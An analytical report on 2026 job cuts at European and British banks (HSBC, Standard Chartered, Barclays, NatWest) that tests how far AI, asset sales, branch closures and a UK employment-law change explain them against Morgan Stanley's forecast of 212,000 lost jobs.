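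A count of banks' announced cuts should leave out HSBC's 20,000 figure, because the bank never published it. When a bank announces a target, it gives a number and a date, and investors can check its progress in later results. HSBC could drop, halve or double its figure without having to explain the change.

### What HSBC has done since March

HSBC had still not adopted the figure as a target when it published its third-quarter results on 27 October. The targets it repeated that day cover returns, revenue growth and dividends, according to *滙控丨第三季稅前盈利升32% 回購規模維持10億美元* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. The bank also kept its forecast that costs would grow by about 1% in 2026. Pre-tax profit rose 32% to $9.6 billion, but the shares fell 6% because revenue was lower than analysts had expected, KSL's *HSBC's third-quarter revenue misses estimates, shares slide* reported. Disappointed investors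 may press the bank for more savings.

HSBC is preparing changes that could lead to back-office cuts. In August Elhedery told analysts that the bank was redesigning around 50 processes and procedures with the help of AI, as part of work that would take several years. In a television interview that HSBC (2026) published, he said the bank had several hundred uses of AI in operation or on trial and had given AI tools to more than 200,000 employees, nearly its whole workforce. He presented the benefits as higher productivity and better service, and did not mention job cuts.

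Meanwhile the workforce has been shrinking:

| HSBC staff (FTE) | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46,162 | 48,114 | +1,952 (+4.2%) |
| UK | 32,768 | 30,582 | −2,186 (−6.7%) |
| Hong Kong | 26,082 | 25,529 | −553 (−2.1%) |
| Other countries | 106,118 | 101,936 | −4,182 (−3.9%) |
| Total | 211,130 | 206,161 | −4,969 (−2.4%) |

At this pace HSBC would lose 20,000 jobs in four years, within the period that Bloomberg's sources gave, even if it never approved a plan to cut them. The total alone would not show whether AI was the reason. HSBC has announced 15 exits from businesses or countries since the start of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it finished selling its South African business and its retail bank in Sri Lanka, and closed its retail bank in Bangladesh. These exits probably explain part of the fall in "other countries".

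The cuts so far have also come in different places than Bloomberg's sources expected. India, where HSBC has large service centres, gained almost 2,000 jobs. The UK had 15% of the staff but accounted for 44% of the net reduction, and most of its losses came in the first half of 2026.

AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the British job losses. HSBC sold its UK life insurance business during that half-year. It had also been closing its units that advise on mergers and share issues in the UK, continental Europe and the US. Removing senior posts also tends to cut jobs in the country where a bank has its head office. Some British work may have moved to India as well, although the staff figures cannot show that.

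### Standard Chartered's target for 2030

Standard Chartered does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In May 2026 it told investors in Hong Kong that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. These are support jobs, similar to what Morgan Stanley's analysts call central services.

Standard Chartered had about 52,000 support roles, so 15% is 7,800. Press reports, including *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, rounded this to 8,000. Bill Winters, the chief executive, puts the total workforce at about 100,000, so the cut is just under 8% of all staff. The bank would have to cut 10,000 support jobs, or 19% of them, to reach Morgan Stanley's original 10% through these departments alone. Its target of "more than" 15% allows for that, but the bank has not promised it.

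The pace is also moderate. Spread evenly from May 2026 to the end of 2030, 7,800 job cuts come to about 1,700 a year, or 1.7% of all staff, compared with 2% a year in the January forecast. DBS, a Singaporean bank, said in 2025 that it would cut 10% of its staff over three years because of AI, about twice as fast.

Standard Chartered has cut jobs faster than its new target requires without shrinking its workforce. In November 2026 Winters told a conference in Hong Kong that the bank had about 100,000 employees when he took over 11 years earlier and has about 100,000 today. Over that period it removed about 25,000 jobs through automation and created as many others. The cuts averaged roughly 2,300 jobs a year, a third more than under the new target.

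The comparison is not exact, because Winters used round numbers for the whole bank and the target covers only support jobs. But it shows why it matters whether the 15% is gross or net of new hires, which press reports leave unclear. If it is gross, Standard Chartered could meet the target, with many people losing their jobs, and still employ 100,000 people in 2030. Winters offered the history as reassurance, saying that retraining could ease employees' fears and that if people left anyway, the bank could attract new ones.

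### Income per employee

Alongside the job cuts, Standard Chartered set a target of raising income per employee by about 20% by 2028. It also aims for a return on tangible equity of about 18% by 2030. Tangible equity excludes goodwill and other intangible assets.

A bank can raise income per employee by earning more or by employing fewer people. The table shows three ways Standard Chartered could achieve a 20% increase, starting from its present workforce of about 100,000.

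| Change in staff | Income growth needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 20% |
| 7,800 fewer, all gone by 2028 | 10.6% |
| 16,700 fewer | None |

The first row is plausible. Income in the first quarter of 2026 was a record $5.9 billion, 9% higher than a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, the bank would reach its target in a little over two years without cutting any jobs. Meeting the target would therefore be weak evidence that AI had replaced anyone. The second row is generous to the bank, because the deadline for the job cuts is two years later than the deadline for income per employee.

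### "Lower-value human capital"

Winters's wording drew more attention to the plan than the number did. At the May event he said the bank would in some cases replace "lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital, meaning it would spend money on technology to do work that people now do. Critics took the phrase as a judgement on the employees. Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the remark disturbing, and Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, thought it clumsy.

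Winters apologised on LinkedIn to colleagues he had upset and posted a transcript of his remarks at the event. He also stressed that the bank was paying to help staff whose jobs were at risk from automation.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks in the city, asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a pretext for ordinary job cuts, 凤凰网 reports. The suspicion is reasonable, because investors tend to like AI savings and the bank's record income makes it hard to present the cuts as a necessity. Its Hong Kong shares rose 2.5% on the day of the announcement. But a profitable bank can better afford the technology, and Winters' figure of 25,000 automated jobs suggests that replacing support work with software is an old policy at Standard Chartered.

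In August, Standard Chartered announced in a press release, *Management Team Update*, that Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, would take charge of payments processing, trade operations and the service centres from 1 October. She already led strategy and staffing, so she now oversees both the retraining and much of the work the bank wants to automate.

The bank has disclosed less about the technology. Winters said in July that it uses both Chinese and American AI models, according to the Bloomberg journalist who interviewed Elhedery. In an October interview with the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, *Standard Chartered CEO calls for AI guardrails* (2026), he said human judgement would remain key to jobs.

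### Jobs at European banks and jobs in Europe

Standard Chartered's cuts will fall most heavily on its back-office centres in Chennai and Bangalore in India, Kuala Lumpur in Malaysia, and Warsaw in Poland, the only one of the four in Europe.

HSBC's workforce is similarly spread out. At the end of 2025 it had 32,294 full-time-equivalent staff in the UK, 15.5% of its total. Scottish Financial News reports around 34,700, perhaps because it counts people rather than full-time equivalents. On either figure, about five in six HSBC employees worked outside the UK. HSBC had almost 50% more staff in India than in the UK.

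Banks built these centres to save money. A bank can process payments, match accounts and check customers in a few places where wages are lower, instead of keeping a separate back office in each country. A clerk in Bangalore may handle the paperwork for a customer in Birmingham. If software takes over that work, the job is lost in India, even though the customer and the bank that saves money may both be British.

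Morgan Stanley's analysts expected most cuts to fall on central services. HSBC and Standard Chartered have already moved much of that work to Asia, so the more closely their cuts follow the forecast, the fewer of the lost jobs will be in Europe.

HSBC and Standard Chartered together employ about 309,000 people. If both are among the 35 banks on Morgan Stanley's unpublished list, they account for nearly 15% of the list's 2.12 million staff. Other banks on the list may also have many staff outside Europe. Santander, for example, has large subsidiaries in Brazil and Mexico, and Barclays' autumn cuts are also worldwide.

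How many European jobs are at stake depends on where a bank chooses to cut. Suppose HSBC did remove 20,000 jobs:

- If the cuts were spread evenly across its workforce, the UK would lose about 3,000.
- If they followed the pattern of the year to June 2026, it would lose about 8,800.
- If they fell almost entirely on service centres in Asia, it would lose very few.

As at Commerzbank, hiring abroad can hide job losses in the home country. HSBC has added jobs in India while cutting them in Britain, and it chose Singapore for its new AI centre, according to HSBC's *Latest news* (2026). But HSBC is also recruiting in Britain for its wealth management business, according to an October headline on Now財經台.

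The forecast also leaves out many bank jobs in Europe. American banks employ thousands of people in London, Dublin and Warsaw, and AI could replace them just as easily. Cuts to those jobs would not count towards the 212,000 because the employers are not European. Europe could therefore lose fewer or more bank jobs than the forecast gives for European banks.

The savings also depend on where the jobs are cut. At HSBC's average cost of $103,000 per employee, cutting 20,000 jobs would save about $2.1 billion a year, or 5.9% of its costs. Service centre staff in India and Malaysia generally earn much less than that average. If they cost half as much, cutting 20,000 of their jobs would save just over $1 billion, or 2.9%.

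This may help explain why the savings in Morgan Stanley's May forecast look low relative to the job cuts it predicts. The savings would make more sense if the analysts expected many of the cuts to fall on low-paid service centres abroad. In that case, shareholders would gain less from each job cut than the headline suggests, and European governments and unions would have fewer job losses to worry about.

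The effect could weaken over time. Banks save money by sending work to Asia because wages are lower there, but those savings shrink as AI reduces the number of people needed. Once AI handles most of a process, a bank has less reason to keep the remaining staff far from its managers and customers. Some of the work could return to Europe, although far fewer people would do it. Neither bank has announced such a move, and HSBC was still adding staff in India in the first half of 2026.

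## Barclays and NatWest: the cuts of autumn 2026

Barclays and NatWest, two of Britain's largest high-street banks, reported job cuts eight days apart in October 2026. Morgan Stanley's analysts had by then widened their forecast from 10% to a range of 10% to 20%, so the cuts are relevant to both forecasts. Barclays said how many jobs it would cut and by when, while NatWest reported only jobs it had already cut. Newspapers linked both sets of cuts to AI, but neither bank has published how many jobs AI replaced.

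### Barclays: 5,000 jobs in one year

On 22 October, Barclays said it would have about 5,000 fewer full-time employees by the end of the year. About 1,000 had gone in the first half, according to Ingham's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (2026). The bank put the cut at 5% of its staff worldwide. Bot Mutiny's *Barclays to Cut About 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Productivity Gains* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, gives a workforce of 93,000, which would make the cut 5.4%.

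Both percentages are more than twice the 2% a year that Morgan Stanley's January forecast implies. Barclays would have to cut only another 4,300 jobs after this year, or about 1,100 a year, to lose 10% of its 93,000 jobs by 2030. It would have to cut 3,400 a year to lose 20%.

Barclays' finance director, Anna Cross, spoke of an expected "reduction" in employees, which suggests a net figure, but she did not say whether the bank had subtracted new hires. Barclays told Cameron (2026, *AI is coming for bankers*) that the cuts are worldwide. MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026) cites media reports that most would probably be in Britain. If so, the Barclays plan is better evidence about jobs in Europe than the cuts at HSBC or Standard Chartered.

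### Support functions and developers

A Reuters story carried by Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), reported that about 60% of the job cuts would affect support functions. That would be about 3,000 jobs. But in the results speech, quoted in Mawson's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026), Cross applied the 60% to the bank's restructuring "actions". EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) points out that the figure is not a stated share of the jobs.

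The difference matters because Barclays also uses the word to describe spending. It booked £201 million of "structural cost actions" in the third quarter and planned about £300 million more in the fourth. If the 60% is a share of that spending, the share of jobs could be lower, since developers usually earn more than call centre staff and cost more to lay off.

Cross said the support cuts included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", but did not say how many of the 3,000 were developers. Cameron's article describes the cuts to support functions as "meaning" fewer developers, as if all 3,000 were.

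Cuts among developers weaken the argument that new technology jobs will offset some of the losses elsewhere. Carsten Maple, a professor of cyber systems engineering at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that AI was increasingly automating specialist work such as software development, whereas earlier discussion had focused on routine and entry-level jobs.

Demand for developers could still recover. Sky News reported that HSBC's chief information officer has ordered the bank's entire technology workforce to work on resisting cyberattacks, according to Butcher's *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas*.

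The rest of the cuts are presumably in customer-facing jobs. Cross said that better apps and other customer technology had reduced call centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that the average branch had about 10% fewer employees. Mawson's report attributes the drop in branch staff to new staffing arrangements, not to AI.

### Savings of £1.1 billion, and costs that hardly fall

Barclays expects gross efficiency savings of more than £1.1 billion in 2027. That is 6% of the £18.5 billion it expects to spend in 2026, in the middle of the 4% to 9% that Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast.

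The 5,000 job cuts can account for only part of the £1.1 billion saving, which works out at £220,000 per job. HSBC's average employee costs $103,000 a year, or about £77,000. At that rate the cuts would save £385 million, roughly a third of the total. The rest would have to come from suppliers, property, software and earlier cuts.

The savings are also gross, and Barclays expects its costs to fall by only £100 million, to £18.4 billion in 2027. Higher pay, other inflation and new spending will absorb about £1 billion. If the 2026 figure includes the £500 million of structural cost actions from the second half of the year, the bank's ordinary running costs may rise. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) quotes the bank's aim as cutting costs "to generate capacity for investment", so Barclays never promised to pass the whole saving to shareholders.

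If the whole £500 million went to the 4,000 people due to leave in the second half, they would receive an average of £125,000 each, and the bank would recover the money in about 20 months. The true average is probably lower, because closing offices and ending contracts also costs money.

### What Barclays' executives said about AI

Norman (2026), in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*, describes a change of tone at Barclays between spring and autumn. The main statements from that period are these:

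| 2026 | Speaker | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Vim Maru, head of Barclays UK | Compared AI with cash machines, after which, he said, banks found other work for their staff |
| May | C. S. Venkatakrishnan, chief executive | The "fundamental impact" was coming, but he did not quite see it "yet" |
| October | Venkatakrishnan, in the results speech | Barclays would use AI "at scale", but it was "the icing on the cake, not the cake" |
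| October | Venkatakrishnan, asked how many cuts were due to AI | AI "has an important role to play", perhaps a more important one in future |
| October | Anna Cross, finance director | AI was one reason for having fewer developers |

Norman also reports that Venkatakrishnan credited AI in October with the "bulk of efficiency gains", but the longer quotation from the Guardian, in Bot Mutiny, shows that he was crediting investment in technology and simpler processes. Venkatakrishnan said that Barclays had invested deeply in technology and simplified its processes, then added, "That is driving the bulk of the efficiency gains that you've seen so far." He turned to AI only afterwards. His comment therefore does not contradict the remark about the cake or mark a reversal since May.

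On this reading, the chief executive hardly changed his position. In the results speech, too, he described AI as an addition to a larger overhaul, in which Barclays is standardising its data and modernising its infrastructure. The bank was still testing some of its AI in a programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. Ingham reports that the programme included eight firms, began in April and was due to finish by the end of the year.

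Cross's remark about developers is the strongest evidence that AI has already eliminated jobs at Barclays. It is compatible with what Venkatakrishnan said, because AI could greatly affect programmers without having much effect on the bank as a whole. But if 3,000 of the 5,000 cuts are in support functions, and only some of those are developers, AI's effect on developers explains fewer than 3,000 cuts. AI may also have replaced some call centre work, but Barclays did not separate its effect there from that of other technology.

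The trade union Unite accused Barclays of using AI "as an excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". The union and the bank's chief executive agree that AI is not the main cause of the cuts, but disagree about whether the jobs had to go. Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, wanted Barclays to retrain people instead. In response, Barclays pointed to the £150 million it is investing in employees' skills by 2030. That is less than a third of what it planned for structural cost actions in half a year.

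Companies have become more willing to cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Mawson reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that tracks job-cut announcements, showing that employers mentioned AI for 21% of the cuts they announced between January and September 2026. Mawson also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported such a reduction in 2026. The two sources measure different things, so they do not prove that employers exaggerate. They are a reason to give more weight to Barclays' statement about developers, which specified the job affected and how, than to the headlines about all 5,000.

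### NatWest: 1,400 fewer jobs in nine months

NatWest reported on 30 October that its staff had fallen by 1,000 in the third quarter and by 1,400 since the start of the year. According to Norman, around a quarter of the cuts came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy service. That would be about 250 people if the share refers to the third-quarter cuts, or 350 if it refers to the cuts since the start of the year. As with ABN Amro's sale of Alfam, some of these jobs may have moved to the buyer.

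Excluding Mentor staff, NatWest cut between 1,050 and 1,150 jobs in nine months. The lower figure is equivalent to 1,400 a year, or 2% of a workforce of 70,000. NatWest employs fewer people than that, so it is cutting jobs at least as fast as the January forecast implies. The cuts also sped up during the year. In the first half, the bank lost an average of 200 people a quarter. Even if all the Mentor staff left in the third quarter, NatWest cut at least 650 other jobs in those three months.

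The count excludes staff at Evelyn Partners, a wealth manager that NatWest bought in 2026. As with ABN Amro, the total including them will have fallen by less, or may have risen.

The purchase added to the bank's costs. Third-quarter income rose from £4.33 billion to £4.64 billion, but operating profit before tax rose only 1.9% to £2.23 billion, according to Dow Jones' *NatWest Earnings Boosted by Higher Net Interest Income* (2026). Costs and loan losses together must therefore have grown by about £270 million from a year earlier, despite the job cuts.

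NatWest has been less specific about AI than Barclays. BriefTea's *NatWest Cuts 1,000 More Jobs in AI Efficiency Drive*, which summarises a story in the Independent, says the bank has saved about £420 million and is relying on technology that includes AI tools. Chief executive Paul Thwaite said that roles were changing and would not say whether more cuts would follow. Unlike Cross, he is not reported to have linked a particular group of jobs to AI.

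NatWest's savings figures are also weak evidence about AI in either direction, because most of the savings must have come from something other than this year's job cuts. At £77,000 each, 1,400 jobs would save £108 million in a full year, about a quarter of the £420 million. The cuts will have saved less than that so far, because people left during 2026.

### A deadline in British employment law

British employers had another reason to cut jobs in late 2026. An employee dismissed without a valid reason or a fair procedure can claim up to about £124,000 in compensation for unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act removes that limit from January 2027, after which an investment banker who loses several years of bonuses could claim millions of pounds.

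According to Butcher, six lawyers told Reuters in early December that job cuts in financial services had risen sharply ahead of the change and would probably continue until Christmas. Some employers were moving jobs to countries where it is easier to dismiss staff. Others were asking new recruits to give up future claims in exchange for an agreed exit package, or giving them shares that come with weaker employment rights.

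The timing at Barclays fits, since the bank cut 1,000 jobs in the first half of the year and planned to cut another 4,000 in the second, all before the limit disappears.

But redundancy is a valid reason for dismissal, so the change costs a bank money only if the job has not really gone or the bank fails to follow the procedure. If one dismissed employee in 100 wins a claim worth £200,000 more than the old limit, the average cost of a dismissal rises by £2,000, roughly what a bank spends in ten days on an employee who costs it £77,000 a year. A bank might well bring forward a cut planned for February to avoid that, but it would not dismiss someone whose work it needed.

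The incentive is much stronger for highly paid staff. If the one successful claim in 100 is worth £3 million more than the old limit, the average cost rises by £30,000. Yet people in Barclays' investment bank told Butcher that cuts there had seemed minimal so far. Most of the bank's restructuring concerns support functions, where fewer people could lose enough income to exceed the old limit. A clerk on £60,000 who finds similar work within a year gains nothing from the limit's removal. The law is therefore probably a smaller reason for the cuts at Barclays than at firms dismissing dealers and advisers.

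Barclays also had a simpler reason to finish by December, which would have applied even if Parliament had not changed the law. It has promised investors savings for 2027, and an employee who leaves in December 2026 saves the bank a full year's pay in 2027, compared with half a year's pay for one who leaves in June 2027.

Other events may have influenced the announcement, though not the cuts themselves, since Barclays had already cut its first 1,000 jobs by then. Its profit of £2.3 billion was 12% higher than a year earlier but below analysts' forecasts, because income from trading bonds and currencies had fallen by 19%. Venkatakrishnan said he was disappointed, and news of savings is useful when results fall short. The government was also expected to raise taxes on banks in its Budget six days later, and he had warned in 2025 that higher taxes would lead to job losses.

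The new law could slightly increase the number of job cuts. A bank that is unsure whether AI will replace a team in 2027 has some reason to decide now, while a mistake would cost less. If the law leads banks to move work abroad, Britain loses jobs that still need doing. Neither effect can easily explain 5,000 job cuts at Barclays, and ABN Amro and Commerzbank planned larger cuts without facing such a deadline.

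2026 is a poor year from which to project job losses. At its present rate, Barclays would cut 27% of its jobs in five years, well above Morgan Stanley's range, but some of this year's departures might otherwise have happened in 2027. If the law mainly brought cuts forward, British banks should report unusually few in the first half of 2027. If cuts continue at the autumn's pace, that would suggest the banks need fewer people.

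## Branch closures and the fall in bank jobs before AI

Banks in the European Union cut about a tenth of their jobs in the five years to 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Morgan Stanley originally forecast a 10% cut by 2030, which is about the same proportion that banks had already cut without generative AI. But the decline had stopped by 2023, so another cut of that size would need either a new cause or a return of the old ones.

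### How fast the jobs were going

The best long series comes from the European Banking Federation, which compiles ECB figures and removes the United Kingdom from every year. Saravia and Desouza (2025), in *Banking in Europe*, its statistical yearbook, show 2.79 million bank employees in 2008 and 2.15 million in 2022. That is a loss of 638,000 jobs, or about 45,600 a year. (The yearbook's text puts the fall since 2008 at almost 115,232, but its own yearly figures show a loss of about 597,000 by 2024.)

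Staff numbers fell steadily, dropping every year from 2008 to 2022 and by between 8.4% and 9.9% over every five-year stretch in that period. The largest five-year drop was between 2016 and 2021, when 239,000 jobs were lost.

Much of this followed from mergers. The number of banks and other credit institutions in the EU fell from 7,971 in 2009 to 4,834 in 2024, and a merged bank needs only one head office. The financial crisis also forced some countries to restructure faster than others. Spain, where a property crash led to the rescue of local savings banks, lost 36% of its bank jobs between 2010 and 2025, compared with 8% in France.

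Bank employment then rose slightly in 2023 and by 39,500 in 2024, and the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2025) concluded that the decline since 2008 "has levelled off". The 2026 edition reported that employment fell by 0.80% in 2025, or about 17,000 jobs.

### Where the figure of 920,000 lost jobs comes from

On 22 October 2026, the day Barclays announced its 5,000 job cuts, the headline of an Italian news story about AI and bank job cuts said that Europe had lost 920,000 bank jobs. Zazoom's digest of the story, *Banche l'AI è fattore di grandi tagli nelle big bank globali* (2026), repeats the headline and notes that the text gives neither a period nor a source for the figure.

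The figure matches one that the Italian bank union Fabi calculated from ECB data two months earlier. According to *Bancari, tra fusioni e digitale* (Casadei, 2026), Fabi found that the number of bank employees fell from 3,052,370 in 2010 to 2,130,467 in 2025, a loss of 921,903 jobs, or about 30%. Most of those 15 years came before generative AI.

About half of the loss also appears to be a result of Brexit. The UK belonged to the EU in 2010 and did not in 2025, and Fabi's totals seem to include British staff only in the first year. Its country figures point the same way:

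| | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 615,616 | 520,449 | −15% |
| France | 412,933 | 378,127 | −8% |
| Italy | 321,000 | 257,966 | −20% |
| Spain | 261,389 | 166,231 | −36% |
| All other countries in Fabi's totals | 1,441,000 | 808,000 | −44% |
| The same, without 455,306 UK staff in 2010 | 986,000 | 808,000 | −18% |

The last three figures for "other countries" are calculated from Fabi's totals. A fall of 44% would mean that the smaller countries had, on average, lost a larger share of their bank jobs than Spain. The ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2011) lists 455,306 employees for the UK in 2010. Subtracting them reduces the fall to 18%, the same as in the four large countries together.

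Without the UK, the job losses Fabi reported shrink from 921,903 to about 467,000. That is a fall of 18% in 15 years, or about 31,000 jobs a year. Britain also lost bank jobs over the period, but far fewer than the 455,306 that dropped out of the statistics when it left the EU.

Fabi's 2025 total also casts doubt on the increase in 2024. If employment fell by 0.80% in 2025 to 2.13 million, it was about 2.15 million a year earlier, about 45,000 below the Banking Federation's figure. The ECB may have revised its data after the yearbook came out, in which case employment was flat from 2022 to 2024.

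### Is 42,400 jobs a year fast?

Morgan Stanley's January forecast implies a loss of 212,000 jobs over five years, an average of 42,400 a year. The percentages below are compound rates, so each year's cut is a share of the staff remaining at the start of that year.

| | Jobs lost a year | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU without the UK, 2008–2022 | 45,600 | 1.8% |
| EU without the UK, 2017–2022 | 43,900 | 1.9% |
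| EU with the UK, 2010–2019 | Just under 60,000 | 2% |
| EU, 2025 | About 17,000 | 0.8% |
| January forecast: 10% in five years | 42,400 | 2.1% |
| Top of the May range: 20% in five years | 84,800 | 4.4% |

The row that includes the UK is approximate because it combines 2010 figures from the ECB and the European Banking Federation with the "little over 2.6 million" employees given for 2019 in the Federation's *Facts and Figures*.

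The January forecast implies slightly fewer jobs lost per year than in the years before generative AI, but a slightly larger share of the workforce, because the sector was larger in 2008. With the UK included, the percentages are almost identical. Extending the earlier trend in 2022, without accounting for AI, would have produced roughly Morgan Stanley's figure.

The forecast decline is, however, about two and a half times as fast as the decline in 2025. Which comparison is fairer depends on why the earlier decline stopped. If banks paused because high interest rates had made them profitable, the old trend could resume by itself when those rates fall. If they had already made most of the savings available from mergers and online banking, a return to 2% a year would need a new cause, and AI is the obvious candidate. ECB data do not show which explanation is right. At the top of the May range,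 banks would lose 4.4% of their jobs a year, more than twice the yearly rate before generative AI. That is 84,800 jobs a year, 1.4 to 1.9 times the earlier number.

The forecast and the official statistics also cover different people. The ECB counts everyone employed by credit institutions in the EU, including small savings and cooperative banks. Morgan Stanley covered 35 large banks, probably including their staff on other continents. The two totals are coincidentally close, at 2.13 million and 2.12 million. Moving a job out of the EU also lowers the ECB's total, but it would not lower a forecast of the banks' worldwide headcount.

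The ECB's figures are also net of hiring. If Morgan Stanley's 10% doesn't subtract new hires, the net decline would be smaller than the old trend.

### Branches have closed faster than jobs have gone

Morgan Stanley's analysts attributed their forecast partly to branch closures, which also began long before generative AI. The number of bank branches in the EU fell by 43%, from about 226,000 in 2008 to 127,000 in 2024, according to Saravia and Desouza. Staff numbers fell by half that percentage.

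Branch closures peaked before 2022 and have since slowed. Banks closed a net 40,400 domestic branches between 2017 and 2022, about 5% of the network each year. Since then they have closed roughly 2.5% a year, including 2.62% in 2025, when 122,889 offices remained.

Britain followed a similar path. It had around 21,600 bank and building society branches in 1986 and fewer than 6,900 in 2024, according to House of Lords Library figures cited in the Countryside Alliance's *Provision of Face to Face Banking Services in Rural Areas* (2026). *Bank branch closures* (Wilson, 2017), a guide that the consumer group Which? has updated into 2026, reports that 20 large providers have closed 6,871 branches since the start of 2015, or 69% of their networks. That would leave them with only about 3,100, so the House of Lords Library's figure must cover more institutions or more kinds of premises.

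Branch closures counted by Which? peaked at 867 in 2017. There were 645 in 2023, 410 in 2024 and 433 in 2025, with 314 scheduled for 2026. Closures have slowed partly because some banks have few branches left that they want to close. Barclays closed 180 in 2023 and six in 2025. HSBC went from 114 to one over the same period, and it closed that one because of a fire.

Branch closures can explain very few of the recent job losses at Barclays and HSBC. The Which? list has no closures by either bank for 2026, although Barclays has not confirmed its data. Yet Barclays is cutting about 5,000 jobs worldwide, and HSBC's British workforce has shrunk by more than 2,000 in a year.

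### Closure plans for 2026 and 2027

Lloyds Banking Group, which also owns Halifax and Bank of Scotland, accounts for nearly three quarters of the planned British closures.

| Bank | Closures in 2026 | Closures in 2027 | Jobs in those branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Banking Group | 232 | 13 | About 1,600 (estimate) |
| Santander UK | 40 | 4 | 291 |
| NatWest Group | 39 | 2 | About 270 (estimate) |
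| The Co-operative Bank | 3 | 0 | About 20 (estimate) |
| Total | 314 | 19 | About 2,200 |

Particle.news' *UK Banks Map Out 2026 Branch Closures as Digital Use Surges* reports that Santander's 44 closures put about 291 roles at risk, or about 6.6 per branch. The estimates for the other banks use the same ratio and could be wrong if those banks are closing larger or smaller branches.

Santander says it is closing branches because customers now complete 96% of transactions digitally, according to Which?'s *Santander to close 40 branches in 2026*. Lloyds also cites digital banking, along with falling branch visits. Wilson reports in *Lloyds Banking Group to close 232 branches in 2026* that customers of any of the group's three brands can now use any of its branches. Where a Halifax is near a Lloyds, the group can close one and keep most of the customers. Neither bank's explanation for the closures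 depends on AI.

The British closures together affect about 2,200 jobs, equal to 1% of the 212,000 job losses Morgan Stanley forecasts. Société Générale's reported plan to close 40 French branches from 2027 would add fewer than 300 at the same number of jobs per branch.

### Why a closed branch removes fewer jobs than it had

Santander put 291 roles "at risk", but fewer than 291 people may lose their jobs. The bank still had to consult the union, and it may offer some of the affected staff other work.

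Branch staff are often easier to place than back-office staff. They know the products and are used to dealing with customers. A nearby branch may have a vacancy, or may need more people because some of the closed branch's customers will go there. Other employees take travelling or telephone roles. Lloyds has more than 170 "community bankers", who see customers in local venues after a branch has closed. Some older employees retire instead.

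Redeploying a cashier keeps that person employed, but the bank may still end up with one post fewer. This happens if the cashier fills a vacancy for which the bank would otherwise have recruited. The total stays the same only if the cashier takes a new post, for example because a neighbouring branch needs an extra person.

Evidence indicates that banks do create such posts. According to the Italian union Fisac Cgil, the consultancy Kantar found that the 28 countries then in the EU lost 444,200 bank jobs between 2007 and 2016, but that the average number of employees per branch rose. Banks were concentrating their staff in fewer, larger branches. Fisac Cgil's *Banche* reports that the number of branches in Italy fell by 20% in five years, while staff fell by only 6%.

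The Italian figures give a rough estimate of how many jobs survive branch closures. About half of UniCredit's Italian staff worked in branches or otherwise with customers in 2021. If that was typical, and every job in a closed branch had disappeared, closing a fifth of all branches would have cut total staff by about 10%. The actual fall was 6%, including job losses at head offices, so at least two fifths of the branch jobs must have reappeared elsewhere in the banks.

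Banks can also cut branch staff without closing branches, as Barclays has done, so a count of closures misses these cuts. In Cyprus, banks lost 259 employees in 2025 while the number of branches stayed at 193, according to SigmaLive's *Cyprus banks cut 4,634 jobs and close 370 branches in ten years*.

### How many of the 212,000 jobs closures could supply

If the EU keeps losing 2.62% of its bank offices a year, about 15,300 will close in five years. Britain would lose another 2,000 over the same period if 400 close each year. The table also shows how many EU offices would close at the faster pace of 2017 to 2022.

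| Over five years | At the 2025 pace | At the 2017–2022 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Branches closed in the EU and UK | 17,300 | 30,700 |
| Jobs in those branches, at 6.6 each | 114,000 | 203,000 |
| Jobs at the 35 banks, if they account for half | 57,000 | 101,000 |
| Jobs lost, if two fifths of the posts reappear elsewhere | 34,000 | 61,000 |
| Share of the 212,000 | 16% | 29% |

On these assumptions, branch closures at today's pace would account for about a sixth of the forecast job losses. The other 178,000 would have to come from central services, smaller teams in the branches that stay open, or other parts of the banks.

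The least certain step is the assumption that Morgan Stanley's 35 banks made half of the closures. That share is probably too high, because Germany alone accounted for about half of the EU's net loss of domestic branches in 2024, and its many local savings banks and cooperatives are unlikely to be on a list of large banks that investors follow.

The ratio of 6.6 jobs per branch may also be too high, since it comes from one British bank. Between 2017 and 2022, EU banks lost 5.4 jobs for every branch they closed, including every job lost in head offices and back offices. A lower ratio would further reduce the contribution from closures.

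Even if the 35 banks closed every branch and no post reappeared, at most 114,000 jobs would go at the current pace. That is 54% of the forecast, so the analysts must have expected a large part of the cuts to come from elsewhere. This fits their statement that most of the losses would fall on central services.

### Cash rules and shared banking hubs

British rules can delay a closure. Since September 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority has required banks to assess whether a closure would leave a community without adequate access to cash, and to fill any significant gap. The branch or cash machine must stay open until the replacement is ready. Wilson points out that the regulator can't keep a branch open indefinitely.

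The usual replacement is a banking hub, a shared site where Post Office staff run the counter for customers of all the main banks. The banks take turns sending their own employees, typically for one day a week each. There were two hubs at the end of 2021. According to Which?, there are now 240, with another 40 due to open. The governing Labour Party has promised 350.

So far the rules seem to have had little effect on the pace of closures. When Lloyds announced its latest 79 closures, Link, the cash machine network that carries out the assessments, recommended new hubs in only three places, so most of the branches could close without waiting for one. Closures fell in 2024, but the rules applied for only the last three and a half months of that year, and closures rose slightly in 2025.

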